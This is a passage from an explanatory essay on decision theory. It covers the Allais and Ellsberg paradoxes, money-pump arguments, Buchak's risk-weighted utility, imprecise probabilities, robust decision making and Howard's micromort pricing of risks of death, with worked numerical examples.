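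He adds a case in which intransitive choices look sensible. A farmer has three identical fields and doesn't know which of two kinds of season is coming. Corn earns 2 in the first kind and loses 1 in the second, soy does the reverse, and fallow land earns 0. The first field can grow corn or soy, the second can grow soy or lie fallow, and the third can grow corn or lie fallow. If the farmer picks corn over soy, soy over fallow and fallow over corn, the choices form a cycle, but the farm earns 1 in either season. Every other plan except the opposite cycle could earn nothing or make a loss.

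Howard can accept this example. His order rule bans cycles in preferences among prospects. The prospects here are the farm's total results, which the farmer ranks without cycles, and the three plantings are parts of one alternative. A sufficiently risk-averse person who followed all five rules might well plant the same crops.

The argument against the Allais choices is harder to escape, because the person can know everything in advance. Gustafsson generalises a version by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Suppose someone prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, strongly enough to pay $100 for the preferred gamble in either case. A fair coin will decide which choice they face. After heads, they can have Gamble 1 less $100, or Gamble 2 for nothing. After tails, they can have Gamble 4 less $100, or Gamble 3 for nothing. If they act on their preferences, they pay whichever way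 the coin lands. Before the toss, the plan to pay in both cases and the plan to pay in neither offer the following chances.

| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after heads or tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | $100 |
| Never pay | 5% | 50% | 45% | none |

The fee buys no improvement in the chances. Gustafsson concludes that the Allais preferences are irrational, on four assumptions:

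- A person who prefers one deal to another would still prefer it if every prize in it were very slightly worse.
- If every prize in one deal corresponds to an equally likely and better prize in another, the person should prefer the other deal.
- At no point should a person follow a plan when they prefer the prospects of another plan open to them.
- Rational preferences never force a person, in any possible situation, to break a requirement of rationality.

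Someone who rejects reduction can dispute the second assumption. The rows of the table match only after we multiply the probabilities through the coin toss, so they may deny that the plans are equivalent if they care about the stages. They would still have paid $100 for the same chances of the same amounts of money.

Manski's position conflicts with the last assumption, because he thinks advice should concern only the choice a person actually faces. Almost nobody will ever face Gustafsson's coin, or even both of Allais's choices. Manski thinks only rules against dominated actions deserve universal acceptance. An action is weakly dominated if another does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes better. It is stochastically dominated if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of benefit, and a better chance of reaching some. Neither of Allais's choices contains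 a dominated gamble, so by his standard people may choose as they like.

This modest standard gives a decision maker little help. None of Kim's three places dominates another, so Manski would allow all of them. He would describe several ways of choosing among them, including expected utility, without recommending one. He in effect accepts Howard's choice rule, because when there are only two possible results, avoiding a stochastically dominated option means taking the higher chance of the better result. But he rejects using hypothetical comparisons to reduce a complicated choice to that form. Savage, however, whom Manski quotes, wanted his axioms partly to "make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones", and a person facing a hard decision may have no better way to use what they already know about their preferences.

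Foresight doesn't protect the Allais chooser as easily as it protects Pandora. The chooser can resolve before the coin toss never to pay, but if the coin lands heads, they will still prefer Gamble 1 less $100 to Gamble 2 and must act against that preference to keep the resolution. Gustafsson's third assumption rules this out, on the ground that it means freely acting against one's own interests. A defender of resolve can reply that keeping to a good plan is in one's interests, even when a later temptation makes it unattractive.

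The argument also doesn't establish all of expected utility theory, because ruling out the Allais preferences isn't enough. Gustafsson shows this with a deliberately implausible alternative in which some outcomes are good, some are neutral, and some only cancel an equal chance of a good one. A deal's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. These preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they never produce the Allais pattern. They still conflict with expected utility, because a good outcome is better than a neutral one, but a coin toss between good and cancelling is only as good as one between neutral and cancelling. Gustafsson needs further assumptions to exclude such cases, including that a person can compare every pair of deals.

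DiGiovanni and Clifton, two AI safety researchers, raise a different doubt. They accept that it is bad to choose a sequence of actions certain to leave a person worse off, but they argue that this shows only that a person's behaviour should look as if it maximised some expected utility. A person can avoid sure losses without writing down a utility or a precise probability.

That doesn't help the Allais chooser, whose behaviour fits no utility for the million. But it matters for Howard. His rules describe a procedure, so he needs a reason to prefer it to the others. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that simplicity might be one. Decision analysts also have a practical reason. They usually solve a decision tree backwards, replacing each later branch with its value before considering the earlier ones, and *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* (1986) identifies independence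 as necessary for this.

### Weighing risk across the whole deal

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives the most developed defence of the Allais choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person may care about both how much they want each prize in a deal and how the prizes are spread, including how bad the worst result is. The substitution rule forbids caring about the spread because it requires a person to value each branch of the deal without regard to the others.

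In her theory, a person starts with the utility of the worst result and adds each possible improvement on it. The weight on an improvement depends on the chance of doing at least that well, but needn't equal that chance. Suppose the person squares the chance, and the million has a utility of 0.6:

- Gamble 1 is worth 0.6.
- Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 0.6 + 0.10² × 0.4 = 0.592.
- Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 0.6 = 0.0073.
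- Gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × 1 = 0.01.

This person takes Gambles 1 and 4, and would do so for any utility of the million from about 0.34 to 0.82. Going from certainty to a 99% chance lowers a gamble's value far more than losing one percentage point from an already small chance.

The example also shows where Buchak departs from Howard. This person is indifferent between the certain million and about a 77% chance of $5 million, because 0.77² is about 0.6. Howard would take 0.77 as the million's utility in every gamble, and so would recommend Gamble 2. Buchak would say that the 77% reflects both how much the person wants the money and how they feel about risk, and that the second depends on the rest of the deal.

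The objection that this counts risk twice depends on Howard's definition of utility, which Buchak doesn't accept. Her preferences also don't lead to dominated choices in a single decision. Gustafsson notes that she accepts a stronger principle of dominance than the one his argument uses.

Before the toss, the person in the example agrees that never paying is the better plan, yet she would pay a small enough fee after either result. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention one possible defence, the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice" view. It treats the person before the toss and the person after it as, in effect, different decision makers, so the later person has no duty to avoid a loss that only the earlier person sees. But the earlier person should still bind the later one if possible, for instance by leaving irrevocable instructions with a friend. Someone who follows Howard's rules doesn't need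 to do this, because the plan that looks best before the toss still looks best after it.

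## Unknown odds and risks of death: must everything have a number?

Allais told people the exact odds of every gamble. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices in which people don't know all the odds. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
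|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| Bet on black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow.

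No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Every bet offers the same two prospects, $100 or nothing, so under the choice rule a person should prefer whichever bet is more likely to win. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours.

- Preferring red to black requires r > b.
- Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires b + y > r + y, so b > r.

The utility of $100 appears in neither line, so risk aversion can't explain the pattern. Buchak's theory can't either, because the weight it gives to winning still rises with the probability of winning. The Ellsberg chooser breaks Howard's probability rule, which requires one probability for each prospect.

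Savage's system derives probabilities from a person's preferences, so the same choices break a different axiom, the sure-thing principle. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates the principle with a three-horse race that has the same payoffs as the table. Someone who prefers a bet on horse A to a bet on horse B should also prefer a bet on A and C to a bet on B and C, because both of the combined bets pay the same if C wins.

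### Howard's answer

Howard addressed the general problem in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988), using nuclear power plants and coins as examples. He held that a probability describes a person's information, so being unsure about a probability meant being unsure about what he called the definitive number. A person who knew this number would adopt it as their probability. For drawing a black ball, the definitive number is the number of black balls divided by 90.

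Howard argued that for a single draw, with no chance to learn more first, consistency requires a person to use the mean of the definitive number. Someone with no reason to expect more black balls than yellow has a mean of 30/90 and should be indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices. Someone who suspects the organiser of skimping on black should bet on red in the first choice and on red or yellow in the second.

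Uncertainty about the mixture does matter when there is more than one draw. Suppose that every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, and that each ball drawn goes back into the urn. The chance of two reds in a row is about 11%, but the chance of two blacks is about 15%. A black ball on the first draw is evidence that the urn holds many, so it raises the probability of a second black from 33% to 45%. Howard showed that one failure in a group of apparently safe power plants can greatly raise the probability of another in the same way.

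*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) applies similar reasoning to official guidance, which urges risk analysts to report how unsure they are of their probabilities. Such reports often have no value as information because they couldn't improve the decision.

A well-known argument with a coin supports Howard's answer. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mixture, because half of 60/90 is 1/3. This is the same chance as betting on red. Yet a typical Ellsberg chooser thinks black and yellow are each worse than red, even though the toss always leads to one of those two bets.

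### Sets of probabilities

The Ellsberg chooser can reply that the two probabilities of 1/3 have different origins. Red's comes from counting balls, while black's comes only from having no reason to favour black or yellow. A person can express this difference with a set of probabilities, in which the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. One way to choose with such a set is to value each bet by its lowest expected utility. Red is then worth 1/3 and black 0, while black or yellow is worth 2/3 and red or yellow only 1/3. These values produce Ellsberg's pattern. The same method explains why the person would toss the coin, since tossing it protects against an urn that is short of one colour.

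Sets also seem to describe more accurately how people bet. Pawitan and Lee describe a test in which John names a price for a bet that pays $100 if a politician wins re-election, and Patrick then decides whether John must buy or sell at that price. If John's probability is 0.25, his safest price is $25. They concede that in reality John would have no exact price in mind, and they call the precision a mathematical convenience. He might be willing to buy at $10 or sell at $40, but not to do either at prices in between.

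But the worst-case rule can cost a person money. Suppose someone who follows it holds a bet on red or yellow and pays $1 to swap it for black or yellow. After the draw, the organiser announces whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win and the dollar was wasted. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black, and the person pays another dollar to swap back to red. Either way, they would have done better to keep the original bet. Like the Allais chooser, they can avoid the loss only by acting against a preference.

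A set also needs limits. These are known for the urn, but John has to choose two exact numbers, $10 and $40, instead of one. Under the worst-case rule, every decision then depends on the extremes, however far-fetched they are.

### When people can't agree on a model

Planners of water supplies or climate policy often disagree about both the odds and how their actions would affect the world. For such cases, researchers associated with the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed strategy, simulate it in many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. They want a strategy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. In an ordinary analysis, they would first settle on the probabilities and then look for the best alternative.

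Kim's party shows one difficulty with this. If she and a co-host can't agree on the chance of sun, they might choose the place whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall in utility from the best place for that weather. The largest regret is 0.67 for the garden, 0.43 for indoors and 0.35 for the porch, so they should choose the porch. If they choose the place with the best worst case instead, they should go indoors, where the utility can't fall below 0.57. Both are reasonable ideas of robustness, so the co-hosts need another reason to choose between them.

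Leaving out probabilities is also hard. Planners who don't simulate a meteor strike, for example, have judged it too unlikely to include. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, objects that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to avoid quantifying anything. They trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, but according to Cooke, Knight meant subjective probability and hoped for a scientific way to measure it.

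These methods compete with Howard's rules less than they seem to. Kim and her co-host need to agree only on whether the chance of sun is below 0.47, between 0.47 and 0.87, or above 0.87. If they can't agree even on that, Howard's rules don't give them an answer either, because the rules are for a single decision maker.

### Chicken, cake and death

The equivalence rule fails if a person refuses to trade one prospect for another at any odds. Suppose someone prefers cake to chicken and chicken to death, but thinks that no improvement in dinner is worth any added chance of dying. If they must choose between chicken and a deal that gives cake with probability p and death otherwise, they take the chicken whenever p is below 1. They take the deal at p = 1, since the cake is then certain. No value of p makes them indifferent, so chicken has no preference probability.

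The 2011 posts that taught the rules with toy ponies used these three prospects in passing, and readers responded. One suggested limiting the rules to prospects a person can put a dollar value on, which would exclude anything worth dying for. The author replied that people feel they have absolute priorities but actually make trade-offs, because those who scoff at risking death for cake still go out to buy it, which carries some risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same argument about people who would never stake their lives on winning $10 but would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

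Another reader asked whether the author was describing how people choose or prescribing how they should. The question is awkward for anyone who defends Howard's rules, because if the choices of Allais's subjects can't refute the substitution rule, then trips to the bakery can't prove the equivalence rule. A third reader gave a better reply, that going out for cake seems perfectly rational even after one has thought about the danger. Anyone who agrees should give up the claim that no pleasure is worth any risk.

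Someone who still holds that view can follow the author's method of minimising the chance of dying and then choosing the tastiest dinner among the safest options. This method ranks every deal without cycles and satisfies independence, so the arguments against the Allais choices don't apply to it. But almost every action affects the chance of dying at least slightly, so taste would hardly ever count.

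The first reader accepted the rule for most purposes but still thought some things might be priceless. The author answered by comparing two factories, one whose managers put a dollar value on workers' lives and one whose managers call those lives priceless. Workers may feel more comfortable at the second factory, but its managers keep it running even though accidents are possible. They also accept some risk in return for output, without stating what value they place on a life.

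### The price of a micromort

Howard did want people to work out a price for risks of death, at least for themselves. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, credit him with proposing the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, in the 1970s. In his early estimates, smoking 1.4 cigarettes or drinking half a litre of wine added one micromort. In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (1989), he put the risk from motor vehicles at about 270 micromorts a year.

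An article by Howard describes one way to find the price a person puts on a small risk of death. The person imagines having a fatal disease. A free treatment always works but involves 24 hours of terrible pain. They state the most they would pay for a painless cure, perhaps $50,000. They then imagine that the painless cure is free but might kill them, and state the largest risk they would accept, perhaps 0.5%. Both answers measure how much they want to avoid the same pain, so to them losing $50,000 is as bad as a 0.5% chance of death. That chance is 5,000 micromorts, which makes their price $10 per micromort.

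If a driver incurs one micromort in roughly 370 miles, as in Britain, then at this price driving 3.7 miles for a cake carries a risk worth about ten cents. If cake is worth $5 more to this person than chicken, they should accept up to half a micromort to get it. The preference probability of chicken, which the equivalence rule requires, is then 0.9999995.

*The value of life* (2020) derives this kind of price from expected utility. Set the utility of death at 0, and let U(W) be the utility of living with wealth W. A person who faces a probability p of a fatal fall can buy a safety net for C dollars. Without the net, their expected utility is (1 − p) × U(W). With it, their utility is U(W − C), which for a small C is about U(W) − C × U′(W), where U′(W) is the extra utility of one more dollar. The two are equal when C = p × U(W)/U′(W), so the price is the probability multiplied by U(W)/U′(W),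 a fixed "value of life".

The approximation does not hold for large risks. The patient above has a value of life of $10 million, but few people would agree to die for that sum, and few could pay it to stay alive. Howard's *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis* (1980) described a model that covers both situations, in which a person trades length of life against how much they can spend while alive. The model assumed that people turn all their money into a constant yearly income. Smith and Keeney's *Your Money or Your Life* (2005) built on it by letting people save and borrow.

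Their example is Jack, a healthy 30-year-old professor who earns $60,000 a year. They measure his utility in years of healthy life, with death at 0. Jack expects 44.15 more years, but because his money is limited, they are worth only 42.18 to him. He values one of these units at $195,878, so his price for a micromort is about $8.26. Their formula gives roughly these prices for larger immediate risks:

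| Chance of dying | At $8.26 per micromort | Most Jack would pay to remove it | Least he would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $8,300 | $8,200 | $8,400 |
| 1% | $83,000 | $75,000 | $94,000 |
| 4% | $330,000 | $240,000 | $860,000 |
| 5% | $413,000 | $280,000 | no sum is enough |
| 100% | $8.3 million | $1.2 million | no sum is enough |

Jack's means limit what he can pay to avoid a risk, but not what he would accept to take one. Even unlimited wealth, though, would raise the value of his life only to 44.15, and a 95% chance of that is worth 41.9, less than he has now. Howard had reached the same conclusion with his own model. A person can, without inconsistency, refuse any amount of money to take a large enough risk of death, yet pay only a finite amount to escape certain death.

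Jack's refusal is also consistent with the equivalence rule. If the best prospect is a life with unlimited money and the worst is immediate death, the preference probability of his present life is 42.18/44.15, or about 0.955. He refuses the 5% risk of death because it leaves him a 0.95 chance of the best prospect, which is slightly too low. Much of what people mean by calling life priceless is therefore compatible with the rule, as long as they accept some small risks.

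The numbers themselves are less reliable. When Smith and Keeney varied only their assumption about how willing Jack is to gamble with his yearly spending, the value of a healthy year ranged from about $90,000 to $1.6 million. His price for a micromort would then range from about $3 to $70. Someone deciding whether to buy a safer car would need to know where in that range they fall.

In the cases he measured, Howard found that people facing small risks of death valued their lives at a few million dollars, typically many times the figure economists calculated by other methods, often from what a person's life was worth to others. He considered those methods ethically questionable and thought they exposed people to more danger than those people would accept for themselves. He later extended his approach to severe disability in *On fates comparable to death* (1984), and in the 1989 article he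 applied it to a woman's decision about whether to have a risky scan of the blood vessels in her brain.

### Careers that resist ranking

A person who assigns a preference probability to death is at least assigning it to something that everyone ranks low. Some pairs of prospects are hard to rank at all, yet the order rule requires a person to rank any two. Suppose Kim could become a vet or a translator, and after thinking hard about both, she prefers neither. She could be indifferent, which the order rule allows.

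The small-improvement test checks whether Kim is indifferent between working as a vet and translating. She would prefer the vet's job with an extra $500 a year to the original vet's job. If she were indifferent between the original job and translating, she would also prefer the better-paid job to translating. If she still has no preference between the better-paid job and translating, she wasn't indifferent. Her preferences are then incomplete, because she neither prefers one career to the other nor considers them equally good.

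The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the demand for complete preferences plausible when the options are similar, such as investment portfolios, but less so when they differ widely. For instance, it questions whether a person must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs only the judgments people actually make and doesn't require a judgment about every pair of options. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking any other requirement of rationality. Kim could do this by ranking translating either above both versions of the vet's job or below both.

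Dropping the demand would stop Howard's derivation early. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so Kim can't give each career a single preference probability on the same scale. She could use a range, but then the rules might not recommend anything. For example, if she could only place the utility of an indoor party between 0.5 and 0.7, she couldn't tell whether it was better than the porch at 0.57.

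Incomplete preferences can also lead Kim into a bad series of choices. She might give up the better-paid vet's job for translating, then translating for the original vet's job. She doesn't think either move leaves her worse off, but she ends up $500 a year poorer. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up, although that means judging the second move by her history as well as by the two careers.

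A decision analyst would probably first point out that Kim has to do something, and that putting off the choice is also an alternative. Some economists go further and identify preferences with choices, which makes everyone's preferences complete, since everyone ends up choosing. Howard can't rely on this because Kim will never face most of the gambles that define her preference probabilities, so he needs her judgments about them.

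The analyst's better reply is that Kim's preferences are unfinished. Kim might separate the careers into prospects such as income, hours and place of work, find out more about each, and discover that she does have a view. Cabantous and colleagues observe that an organisation's utilities generally don't exist until an analyst draws them out. This makes the reply plausible, but it also suggests that analyst and client partly create the ranking. Savage advised against any theory that allows incomplete preferences. Pawitan and Lee think incompleteness is unlikely to cause trouble in statistics, but choosing a career is a harder case.

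If Kim still can't rank the careers after all this work, she can pick a preference probability for translating and keep to it. That would protect her from the bad series of choices. But she would have made up the number to satisfy the rule, and an analyst who varied it a little would find that her choice of career depended on it.
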